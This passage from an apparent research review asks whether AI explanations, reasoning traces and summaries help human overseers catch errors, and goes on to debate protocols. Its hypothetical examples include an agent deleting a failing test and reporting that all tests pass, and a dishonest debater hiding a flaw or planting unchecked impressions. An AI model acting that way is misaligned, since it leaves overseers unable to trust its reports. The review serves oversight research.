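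The fourth experiment removed the guessing step. It had 800 participants, used only the two-feature model, and added an even more unusual apartment, with three bathrooms in 350 square feet. Half the participants saw a message flagging the unusual apartments as possible outliers. The table gives the average estimates.

| Apartment | Message | Coefficients visible | Coefficients hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
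| 726 square feet | No | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
| | Yes | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet | No | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| | Yes | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Again, without the message, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model less, by about $110,000 for each apartment. They had made no guess about the model, so anchoring on such a guess can't be the whole explanation. With the message, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment. For the smaller one, it fell to about $50,000 and was no longer statistically significant. The message also helped people who couldn't see the coefficients.

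These results show that people overlooked something in plain view and did better when the screen highlighted it, but they don't show that the screen had too much on it. If the amount of detail were the problem, eight coefficients should have distracted people from the extra bathrooms more than two did, but the number of features had no strong effect on how well people corrected the mistakes. In the fourth experiment, showing only two coefficients was enough to make people worse at correcting them.

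The coefficients may instead have drawn attention to the wrong question. A participant could work out that three bathrooms at $350,000 each add up to $1,050,000, see that this fitted the prediction, and never ask whether a third bathroom was worth anything in such a small apartment. A message about outliers would help in that case too, so the fourth experiment can't separate the two explanations. Misdirected attention fits the results a little better. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues use "overload" to mean a problem of visual attention, and they explicitly exclude load on working memory, so the experiments aren't evidence that two coefficients are more than people can hold in mind.

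Researchers could distinguish overload from misdirected attention by showing people who can't see the coefficients the same number of irrelevant figures. If these people missed the third bathroom as often as those who saw the coefficients, the amount of detail would be the cause. The distinction matters to designers because shortening an explanation would fix overload, but even a very short one can direct attention to the wrong place.

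The experiments were also limited by their use of lay people and only three unusual apartments. Participants received a flat payment of between $1.00 and $2.50, so they earned nothing extra for catching a mistake. In the maze experiments, a larger bonus reduced overreliance, and a professional with more at stake might also look more carefully.

A preliminary test also suggests that overseers' judgments may not stay independent even if they judge each output before seeing the AI's answer. People estimated an apartment's price, saw the model and its prediction, revised their estimate and went on to the next apartment. Those who saw the two-feature model's coefficients soon gave first estimates closer to the model's, probably because they had learned the coefficients. Similarly, an engineer who writes down a verdict on each code change before reading the AI agent's explanation might be applying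 the agent's standards by the fortieth change.

### Detail, understanding and trust

More complete explanations help people understand a system, as Kulesza and colleagues found with a music recommender. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013) also varied soundness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what it covers. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' summary, soundness mattered less than completeness for understanding, but people lost trust when soundness was too low. Participants also reported more mental demand when explanations were very unsound, so simplifying an explanation can make it take more effort to understand if the result stops making sense.

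This is consistent with the apartment experiments. Kulesza and colleagues measured how well people understood the recommender. The apartment participants who saw two coefficients also understood their model best, but they didn't use that understanding to correct the model.

More detail can also make people rely on a system too much. *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) studied healthcare professionals using a prototype to diagnose invented patients with balance disorders. Fuller explanations of the facts behind a diagnosis increased trust but led to overreliance. With less detail, the professionals questioned the system and relied too much on their own judgement. The study was exploratory, but it suggests that changing the length of explanations may only make one of these mistakes more common and the other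 less so.

Bansal and colleagues (2021) found a similar shift in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* Participants judged the sentiment of reviews or answered law school admission questions, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Seeing the AI's answers improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made participants more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

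Explanations can also make people override a model more often without making their overrides more accurate. McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment on fairness by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues. Participants suspected bias when the AI's explanation highlighted gender, so they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override it than when the explanation highlighted features relevant to the task. But these overrides were no more accurate. People can use such an explanation to tell whether a model broke a rule against using gender, but not whether its answer was right.

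### Doctors and lay people

Findings from apartment buyers and film reviewers may not apply to professionals, who know enough to dispute an explanation. *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis on clinicians versus lay people* (Xu et al., 2026) compared lay people with primary care physicians as they diagnosed skin conditions from images, with different kinds of AI help.

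According to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026), written explanations from a language model increased the AI's influence on lay people, whether the AI was right or wrong. Their accuracy rose by 13.4% when the AI was right, more than with the prediction alone, and fell by 21.1% when it was wrong, compared with 14.6% for the prediction alone.

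Physicians were harder to mislead. Their accuracy improved by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% with the prediction alone, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But explanations made their confidence better match whether they were right, which could be valuable if they sought a second opinion on cases they were unsure about.

Even people with medical training don't always benefit from an AI's explanations. *The explainable AI dilemma under knowledge imbalance in specialist AI* studied primary eye care providers who used an AI trained for a specialist's task to decide which glaucoma patients needed urgent referral. The explanations introduced bias without improving the accuracy of the providers and the AI together.

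If explanations leave accuracy unchanged, the time doctors spend reading them is wasted unless it brings some other benefit. Most of these experiments focus on accuracy and reliance, but *Efficiency Pitfalls of Explainable AI in Clinical Diagnostic and Treatment Human-AI Workflows* (2026) examines how explanations affect both ophthalmologists' efficiency and their diagnostic accuracy. A hospital needs both measurements from the same doctors to decide whether an explanation is worth using.

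### Screening innovation proposals

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on how explanations affect people doing a real screening job. In it, 228 evaluators, 72 of them experts, screened 48 proposals submitted to a health equity challenge run by MIT Solve, a programme that supports social innovation. They made 3,002 decisions about whether a proposal should advance.

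One group of evaluators reviewed proposals alone, a second received a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each one, and a third received the recommendation with a written rationale. Evaluators with AI help were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendation than those without it, especially when it recommended rejection. Agreement depended on how persuasive the rationale was and on whether its judgements on different criteria supported the same decision. Evaluators who saw the rationale made no better decisions than those who saw only the recommendation.

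In the 2025 account of the experiment, both groups with AI help made better decisions than the group without it. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers as finding that only recommendations given without a rationale improved decisions. In both accounts, adding a rationale brought no benefit, but in the later one it also cancelled the benefit of the recommendation.

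The researchers argue that rationales suppress "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects a flawed recommendation. Wright quotes them as saying that the rationales do this by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification". A productive override counts as a hit, so the rationales lowered the overseers' hit rate. The harm was greatest when the AI wrongly recommended rejection, and evaluators turned down more proposals that an expert panel would have advanced.

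The overall agreement rate would not have revealed this. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* reports that evaluators agreed with the AI about 75% of the time both with and without a rationale, compared with 54% for evaluators without AI. If the rationales made people follow more of the AI's rejections but left total agreement about the same, either people followed fewer of its recommendations to pass or the increase was small. A company that tracked only how often its reviewers agreed with the AI could miss a substantial change in which proposals they rejected.

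The benchmark is also less certain than the solution to a maze or a maths problem, because four experts decided which proposals deserved to advance before anyone knew which would succeed. An evaluator who disagreed with the panel might have been right about an unusual idea. Still, the same benchmark applied to all three groups, so its flaws don't obviously explain why the rationales failed to help.

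A likely reason is that, in this task, checking a rationale requires much of the work it appears to save. To check a claim that a proposal is too expensive to expand, for example, a person would have to study the proposal's costs. This fits Fok and Weld's argument that explanations help only when they make an answer easier to verify.

Okoone reports that evaluators also advanced fewer weak proposals when they were given rationales. The researchers suggest the same shift towards rejection could be useful in compliance or fraud checks, where letting a bad case through may do more harm than stopping a good one. That would be a reason to accept more false alarms, though the company could get much the same effect by telling reviewers to be stricter.

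### What the averages hide

Reviews that combine many experiments find little benefit from explanations on average. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer et al., 2022) found that people did better with an AI's predictions and explanations than with no AI, but no better than with the predictions alone. In a study that compares only explained predictions with no AI, a benefit from the predictions will therefore tend to look like a benefit from the explanations.

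*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. This gap was not significantly different when the AI gave explanations.

Some explanations may be useful even if the average effect is near zero. The average combines highlighted paths through mazes with lists of weights that nobody could check. It also combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, and an explanation can have opposite effects on the two.

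Suppose an explanation makes an overseer accept ten more of every hundred right outputs and ten more of every hundred wrong ones. Suppose also that whenever the overseer overrules the AI, the final answer is right if the AI was wrong and wrong if the AI was right. The effect on overall accuracy then depends on how often the AI is wrong:

| Share of outputs that are wrong | Change in overall accuracy | Change in hit rate |
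|---|---|---|
| 50% | None | −10 points |
| 20% | +6 points | −10 points |
| 5% | +9 points | −10 points |

The explanation and the overseer's response to it are the same in every row. In an experiment with an unreliable AI, the explanation would seem to have no effect. With a reliable AI, it would look like a clear success, even though the overseer had become worse at catching errors. A bank with an accurate credit model could adopt such an explanation because of these accuracy results, and its overseers could then miss more of the few bad decisions they were there to stop.

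## Whether longer written explanations help people catch errors

A language model can write as much as its developer allows, so a company has to decide whether its overseers see only the model's answer, a summary of its reasoning or the full trace. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) compared these three options in an experiment with 559 people. Compared with showing only the answer, summaries made no difference to how many questions people answered correctly, and full traces made people do worse. The researchers had predicted that both would help.

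### Answers, summaries and full traces

Each participant answered ten questions like those in the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and had to consult a chatbot at least once per question. The researchers chose questions that the chatbot answered correctly half the time, so someone who always copied it would score about 5.

| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
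| People's estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| NASA-TLX workload (0 to 100) | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

People with full traces thought they had done about as well as everyone else, but they scored lower, so they overestimated their scores the most. Workload ratings didn't differ significantly, and trust was higher with either kind of reasoning than without it. A company that asked its overseers only about workload and trust would have found no reason to avoid full traces.

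The full-trace result has two confounds. First, GPT-5 wrote the answers and summaries for the first two groups, but its full traces aren't available, so the traces came from an open model, gpt-oss-20b. Both models got the same number of the chosen questions right, but one may have produced more convincing arguments for its wrong answers. Second, people in the full-trace group had to press a button to see the AI's answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that the button should have helped by giving people a chance to think first. That is plausible, but they didn't test full traces without the button. Neither confound affects the comparison between summaries and bare answers, so the safer finding is that summaries raised trust without raising scores.

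The scores also don't distinguish between catching errors and rejecting correct answers. If people kept all five of the AI's correct answers, an average score of 6.18 would mean they corrected 1.18 of its five wrong ones on average, and a score of 5.46 would mean they corrected 0.46. But they could have reached the same averages by correcting more wrong answers and changing some correct ones. Full traces may have made people miss more errors, reject more correct answers, or both.

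Participants' comments suggest one reason the traces didn't help. About 35% of the full-trace group used the chatbot as their main source of answers, compared with 28% of the summary group. Only 21% of the full-trace group worked out their own answer and then compared it with the trace, while 29% of the summary group did this with the summary. Another 10% found the trace a burden, and one asked the chatbot to "dumb it down".

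### Short, medium and long explanations

A summary and a full trace differ in more than length. Friedman, Wang and colleagues studied length within a single kind of explanation in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026). They asked 24 professionals to judge 15 ChatGPT responses to critical-thinking questions. Each response gave a step-by-step analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion in 42 to 150 words. Eight responses were right, and the researchers had planted errors in the other seven.

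The table shows their estimates, with *d'* calculated from the hit and false-alarm rates.

| Length | Wrong responses caught (95% interval) | Right responses rejected | *d'* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 25% (13% to 42%) | 29% | −0.12 |
| Medium | 54% (36% to 71%) | 19% | 0.99 |
| Long | 31% (17% to 49%) | 21% | 0.32 |

Medium-length responses did best on both measures. With short ones, people were slightly more likely to reject a right response than a wrong one.

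This is weak evidence for a best length. The intervals are wide, and the one for medium responses overlaps both of the others. Each length had only two or three of the seven wrong responses on average, so one unusually easy question could have produced the peak. The researchers also sorted the responses into thirds afterwards instead of setting the lengths in advance, so the medium ones may have differed from the rest in topic or difficulty.

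Whether a longer explanation helps also depends on the kind of error. The researchers changed only the conclusions, so people could catch an error by noticing that the conclusion contradicted the reasoning above it. One participant wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end". The extra sentences in a longer response contained no mistakes. In the painting problem, by contrast, the mistake was in a division, and a version that left out that step would have hidden it.

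Even the longest response takes an average reader only 38 seconds, so the study's results can't be applied to traces of thousands of words. Friedman and colleagues suggest a follow-up that compares explanations of 50, 100 and 150 words, each containing the same information. Until someone runs it, the engineer with sixty code changes has no good reason to ask for 70-word explanations in particular.

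### Longer text and confidence

The effect of length on confidence is clearer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 179 people estimate the probability that a language model's answers were correct. The shortest responses gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and long ones had a median of 64 to 115.

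People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long ones, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word responses, which isn't a meaningful difference.

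These participants had little else to judge the explanations by. Many of the questions were on specialist subjects, and when people overruled the model on multiple-choice questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those same questions. An engineer who knows the code would have better grounds than length for judging an explanation.

*Effects of AI Explanation Length on User Trust and Acceptance* (Maehigashi and Yamada, 2025) tested whether the length of an AI's explanations, written in Japanese, affected how often people accepted its route recommendations. People accepted more recommendations with explanations of 300 or 1,000 characters than with 50. Acceptance didn't differ among explanations of 100, 300 and 1,000 characters, so the effect seems to level off at about 100 characters, or roughly 50 English words. Trust ratings didn't change with length.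 Because choosing a route was a subjective decision, the results can't show whether longer explanations led people to accept bad advice.

People may even prefer a more detailed explanation when it takes more effort to read. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, gave 32 people summary or detailed descriptions of the data behind an AI system, covering topics such as how its developers had collected the data and what it was for. The detailed versions increased cognitive load, but people preferred them, trusted the system more and felt they understood it better. Hiding parts of the text until the reader asked for them made people feel they had learned more but didn't effectively reduce the load. Anik and Bunt conclude that designers should embrace detail instead of minimising it.

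Anik and Bunt are more cautious in their workshop paper on the same study, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026). The load was only moderate even for the detailed versions, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, but people read some parts and overlooked others. The researchers tried to test understanding by asking participants to list the system's strengths and weaknesses, but the answers were hard to mark because people could draw different but defensible conclusions from the same facts. They therefore warn that the detailed versions may have made people feel they understood more than they did. By contrast, people who saw the apartment model's two coefficients did understand it better, but they still corrected its worst mistakes less.

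### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

In an early experiment with a language model, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*) had 80 people judge whether claims were true, using explanations from the summer 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly, and the researchers scored people separately on the claims it got right and the claims it got wrong.

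Some participants saw only the claims. Others also saw ChatGPT's explanation, its arguments for both sides, ten passages from Wikipedia, or the passages and the explanation together. The table shows how often each group judged claims correctly. For *d'*, a hit is a correct judgement on a claim that ChatGPT got wrong, and a false alarm is an incorrect judgement on one it got right.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong | *d'* | Minutes per claim |
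|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 0.25 | – |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 0.74 | 1.0 |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% | 0.76 | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 | 2.7 |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than those who had seen only the claim. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they don't seem to have noticed which ones needed more checking.

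Showing people arguments for both sides made them more willing to disagree with ChatGPT, but not much better at knowing when to. Their accuracy rose from 35% to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but fell when it was right, and *d'* hardly changed. The differences in *d'* are rough, since each group had only 16 people.

Some wrong explanations contradicted themselves. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called the claim false, then said that Hughes had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Contradictions like this accounted for 41% of the reasons people gave when they correctly rejected a wrong explanation. Other errors produced no contradiction. When ChatGPT argued for the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third for career wins, it repeated that he ranked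 third, though he ranked fifth. Someone who didn't know the rankings couldn't catch that mistake by reading carefully.

Language models have improved since 2023, but later experiments had similar results. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people who had an AI's explanation relied on its answers more and caught fewer of its errors than people who had only the source document. They also trusted the AI that wrote the answer more, though they didn't trust the explanation more than the other supporting information. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that reasoning traces and summaries of them both led people to trust wrong answers. It suggests that this happens because they resemble how a human expert would work through the problem.

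In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found that a model's justifications had no clear effect on how accurately people judged its answers. They asked 19 students to judge answers to competition-style maths problems. The students were right 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. The difference is four judgements out of 152, which could easily be chance. The students could already do most of the problems, so a justification could do little to improve their accuracy.

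Better models may not write explanations that make their errors easier to catch. Zhu and colleagues used AI raters to compare seven models and found that the most accurate ones tended to write justifications that were less helpful for judging the answer, mostly when the answer was wrong. They suggest that training models on people's preferences makes justifications for wrong answers more convincing. But the questions a strong model gets wrong are also mainly hard ones, and both people and AI raters would find those errors harder to spot however the model explained them.

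### Which sentence led to which

An overseer may also read a trace to find out why a model did something. This depends on recognising which steps led to which. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can do this, using traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 on school maths problems.

The researchers deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence meant something different, they counted the later sentence as depending on the deleted one. They repeated this for each earlier sentence. They then showed 80 people the trace with four earlier sentences marked, only one of which affected the later sentence. As a hint, participants also saw how the later sentence would change.

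People chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Nobody scored above 48%. They took a median of 44 seconds per question, and taking longer didn't help. On half of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. People did better on DeepSeek-R1's traces (38%) than on Qwen3's (21%).

In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The model's trace included the sentence "Each sprint is 60 meters". Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the length of a sprint made no real difference, probably because the question also gave it, although a reader would naturally connect the two sentences. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", without which the model went on to something else.

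The test therefore measures what prompted the model to write a sentence, which can differ from what makes the sentence true. Someone checking James's total needs only to know that a sprint is 60 metres, and wouldn't be misled by connecting the two sentences about it. The result matters more when an engineer wants to know why an agent deleted a test. The trace might mention a deadline in one line and a faulty test in another, and the engineer could easily be wrong about which line led to the deletion. The trace could still get full marks for legibility, because every sentence in it is clear.

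The experiment used simple problems that both models had solved correctly, so it doesn't show whether people notice faulty steps. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested that by planting errors in reasoning chains. People who agreed with the model and trusted it more tended to detect fewer errors. They rarely noticed missing steps, perhaps because readers are used to filling in what an argument leaves unsaid. This is a problem for anyone who relies on overseers to notice when an explanation leaves something out.

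### Different measures, different results

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) points out that a trace can be accurate or faithful and still make errors hard to find. Readers can likewise do well on one measure and poorly on another. The table shows what happened when people saw more text. A dash means the study's results above don't include that measure.

| Study | More text compared with less | Trust or confidence | Acceptance of AI advice | Accuracy on wrong outputs | Accuracy on right outputs |
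|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anik and Bunt | Detailed or summary | Higher | – | – | – |
| Maehigashi and Yamada | 300 or 50 characters | No change | Higher | – | – |
| Steyvers and colleagues | Long explanation or about nine words | Higher | – | – | – |
| Fernandes and colleagues | Full trace or answer only | Higher | – | Lower for both combined | Lower for both combined |
| Friedman and colleagues | Long or short | – | – | Unclear | Unclear |
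| Si and colleagues | Explanation or claim only | – | – | Lower | Higher |

Several of the apparent conflicts come from comparing different measures. Anik and Bunt recommend more detail and Fernandes and colleagues warn against it, but both found that detail increased trust. Fernandes and colleagues based their warning on test scores, and Anik and Bunt's training-data study had no equivalent measure. Steyvers and colleagues found that length raised confidence in particular answers, while the route study found no effect on trust in general. People can take an AI's advice more often without trusting it more, as they did in the route study.

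Overall accuracy is harder to compare because it depends on how often the AI is right. In the fact-checking experiment, people were right about 74% of the time with ChatGPT's explanations and 59% when they saw only the claims. If ChatGPT had been right on half the claims, like the AI in the LSAT experiment, the same people would have averaged about 61% with explanations and 55% without. Some or all of the improvement may have come from ChatGPT's verdict, which no group saw on its own. In the LSAT experiment, everyone could see the AI's answer, so the comparison measures only the effect of adding the reasoning.

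*LLM4Trust* (2026), a study of language models that judge trustworthiness, reports that explanations improved the accuracy of 20 volunteers on 12 questions by 29% and their confidence by 25%. The volunteers may have followed and checked the steps in the explanations, or adopted answers that were usually right. Their accuracy on the questions the model got wrong would distinguish these possibilities.

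### Where more detail helped

More text did help when it gave readers evidence from outside the model's argument for its answer. In the fact-checking experiment, people given Wikipedia passages judged the claims that ChatGPT got wrong more accurately than people given its explanation. The ten passages came to about 1,900 words, which would take an average reader eight minutes. People spent two and a half minutes per claim, so most were probably searching the text with the help of highlighted keywords. They could skip most of it because they knew which fact they were looking for.

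Zhu and colleagues tested two ways of changing a justification while keeping the answer the same: restyling it and adding information. Restyling it as a numbered list, in simpler words or in more formal language gave inconsistent results. On the easier set of maths problems, every restyled version made AI raters worse at judging the answers. Adding information worked better. For maths, a model compared the solution with several other attempts at the same problem and rewrote it to point out where they conflicted. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones.

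The researchers scored these changes by average accuracy across four equally weighted situations, defined by whether the answer is right or wrong and whether the rater judges it correctly without the justification. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. The comparison with other attempts raised maths scores by 0.02 to 0.08, and the fact-checks raised scores on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09. These gains are modest, and the researchers didn't test the rewritten justifications on people. A company with a model that can check facts reliably might also do better to have it correct the answers.

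Brief statements of uncertainty can also help people catch errors. Steyvers and colleagues selected responses whose wording matched the model's internal confidence, so that "I am not sure" appeared when the model gave its answer a low probability. People distinguished right answers from wrong ones better with these responses than with the model's ordinary explanations. Zhu and colleagues found almost no benefit from a similar change, because their models often failed to detect their own errors. Expressing uncertainty can only help if the model's confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy.

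In all of these cases, the useful addition was something that could conflict with the answer, such as a source, another attempt, a fact-check or a low probability. The paths through mazes helped in a similar way, because people could check them against the walls. A longer argument from the same model often adds nothing that could conflict with the answer, because a model that has made a mistake can go on to produce more text supporting it.

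## Ways to reduce what a person must read and check

People often skip or skim explanations, so developers have looked for ways to reduce the reading required. Some designs keep the reasoning but change how it appears on screen. Others show the overseer only part of the reasoning and rely on a second AI model, a series of small checks or a proof checker for the rest.

### Explaining the exceptions separately

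A short explanation of a model may be wrong about unusual cases, while a detailed one gives people too much to remember. *Incremental XAI* (Bo, Hao and Lim, 2024) proposes giving people one set of weights for typical cases, then only the changes for unusual ones. In its example, each bathroom adds $17,000 to a model's estimate of a house's price. For larger houses, the explanation adds another $51,000 per bathroom, for a total of $68,000.

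Suppose the model uses four facts about a house, and the weights for two of them are different for large houses. Separate explanations for large houses and other houses would contain eight weights. An incremental explanation gives the original four weights and the two changes, so someone who remembers the original four has only two new numbers to read for a large house.

Bo and colleagues designed this to help people understand and remember a model, but the apartment experiments showed that understanding a model better doesn't always help people catch its errors.

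### Reasoning traces with chapters

In *ReTrace*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) tried to make DeepSeek-R1's traces easier to navigate. A second language model divides each trace into phases: defining the problem, reaching a first answer, checking and revising it, and giving the final answer. Readers see a short summary of each phase and can click through to the original text. One layout shows the phases as blocks, the other as a timeline.

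Eighteen people used the plain trace, the block layout and the timeline layout, each for a different problem. Median workload on NASA-TLX was 20.5 with the plain trace, 12.5 with the blocks and 15 with the timeline, but only the reduction with the blocks was significant. People also tended to write better summaries of the model's strategy with the two layouts, though they took about as long as with the plain trace. With each version, 16 or 17 of the 18 people correctly judged whether the model's answer was right, so the problems were too easy to show whether either layout helps people catch errors.

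The layouts did show how much of a trace a reader might be able to skip. Checking and revising took up 65% of the steps in the maths trace and 88% in the reading-comprehension trace. One participant noticed that the model had solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. An overseer who only wants to check an answer could start there, but one looking for signs of misbehaviour couldn't safely skip the rest.

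Another approach is to change what the model writes. In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) had a model write steps that each state a goal, the facts used and the result, so that a reader can check each step by itself. Eighty people judged two correct and two wrong solutions to school maths problems. The group that saw the structured steps gave them higher ratings for usefulness and for ease of use (6.09 versus 5.69 out of 7) than the other group gave ordinary reasoning.

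People given structured steps judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people given ordinary reasoning. Thirteen of the 37 people with structured steps recognised any mistake, compared with 24 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning. Both differences could be due to chance, but neither is evidence that the structure helped.

Repeating the context in every step made the model's output about three times as long, though some of the extra length was formatting code. Schröppel suggests the longer explanations may have offset the benefits. A reader has less to keep in mind at each step but more to read. The study didn't measure the effect on mental effort.

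### Marking suspect steps

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes ReasonDiag, a system that marks possibly faulty sentences in a trace. It searches the web for evidence about factual claims and uses a logic solver to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. On 13 traces, it found about 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it marked were faulty.

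Suppose a trace has 90 sentences that can be checked, about the average in that test, and ten are wrong. At those rates, ReasonDiag would mark about 26 sentences, including eight of the wrong ones. An overseer who checked only the marked sentences would have much less to check but miss the other two errors.

Sixteen people used ReasonDiag on two traces and gave it an average of 6.25 out of 7 for locating errors. One said that finding the cause of an error still took a "fair amount of reasoning", and another couldn't follow the lines connecting the steps once there were many of them. Nobody did the same task with plain text, so the study doesn't show whether ReasonDiag saves time or helps people catch more errors.

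### What a summary leaves out

An overseer can't check what a summary omits. Suppose an AI agent deletes a failing test, runs the others and reports that all tests pass. The report is true and gives the engineer no reason to object. ReTrace keeps the original text a few clicks away, so a suspicious engineer could find the deletion. But an engineer who trusted the summary, as people in the LSAT experiment tended to, would have no reason to look.

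A company could measure the risk that summaries omit faults by planting one known fault in each of 20 traces, summarising the traces and counting how many faults are still visible. If six have disappeared, someone who reads only the summaries can detect at most 14, except by luck.

### Settling one disputed step

In debate, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Each model has a reason to point out the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to search for them.

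As an invented example, model A says that 64 payments add up to £10,480, and model B says £10,300. The judge asks both for a running total halfway through the list. If they agree, the dispute must be about the second half, and if they disagree, it must be about the first. The judge keeps halving the disputed part in this way:

| Total after payment | Model A | Model B | Payments still in dispute |
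|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | £5,200 | £5,200 | 33 to 64 |
| 48 | £7,900 | £7,720 | 33 to 48 |
| 40 | £6,400 | £6,400 | 41 to 48 |
| 44 | £7,250 | £7,070 | 41 to 44 |
| 42 | £6,810 | £6,810 | 43 to 44 |
| 43 | £7,110 | £6,930 | 43 |

The judge looks up payment 43, which is £120. Adding it to £6,810 gives £6,930, so B is right about this step. The judge has done one addition instead of 63. With 1,024 payments, the models would need ten rounds instead of six, but the judge would still do only one addition.

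This shows that A made a mistake, but it doesn't prove the total is £10,300. If both models had misread payment 12 in the same way, they would not have disagreed about it.

In a version of debate called cross-examination, one model sets out its argument step by step, and the other can interrupt at a step it thinks is wrong. The judge then checks only that step. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often win in several ways and can choose among them for its own reasons. For example, a model could prove that a program is safe using only true statements, but choose ones that make a rival product look bad. The judge would reach the right verdict but also form an unchecked bad impression of the rival product.

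### Counting the human judgements

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that in several settings the number of human judgements needn't grow with the length of the task. In its example, a person could evaluate a whole contract by seeing a small number of its sentences, however long the contract is. The model arguing for the correct answer also needn't do much more work than solving the problem would take.

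A fixed number can still be very large. In the version for human judgements that vary, which Holland and colleagues set out, the judge settles a disputed step by taking

$$r = 192\,d^2 \log 100, \qquad d = \lceil 150K \rceil$$

samples, where *K* measures how sensitive the final answer is to small changes in people's judgements. If *K* is 1 and the disputed step is itself a human judgement, the formula requires at least 20 million separate judgements. A practical protocol might need far fewer, because the proof only has to find some number that works for tasks of any length. But the proof doesn't guarantee a review that people could finish.

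Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count the bits of a debate that a judge must inspect to decide it correctly. If a circuit of *s* logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs at most

$$\log_2 s + 3$$

bits. That is about 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion.

Counting the bits a person checks or the judgements they make does not measure the time they spend. A single bit might record whether a contract clause is fair, which could take a lawyer an hour to decide. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) similarly represents human judgement as a function that answers yes or no to each question, with the aim of consulting it as few times as possible. To estimate comprehension cost, a company would also need to know how long each judgement takes, including the time spent reading any context.

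A method that reduces what a person must check would also need an estimate of how often people get these judgements wrong. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their judgements of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

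### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate also depends on the opponent finding the mistake. In the payments example, B could do this by calculating every running total. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) describes the "obfuscated arguments problem", in which a dishonest debater makes an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

Suppose A gives a 64-step argument that a program is secure, and one step is false. B has good reason to think the program isn't secure but can't tell which step is wrong. If B picks one at random, there is a 63 in 64 chance that the judge will find nothing wrong with it and side with A. The judge could instead side with B without seeing a specific fault, but then a dishonest B could defeat any sound argument by claiming it contains a mistake somewhere.

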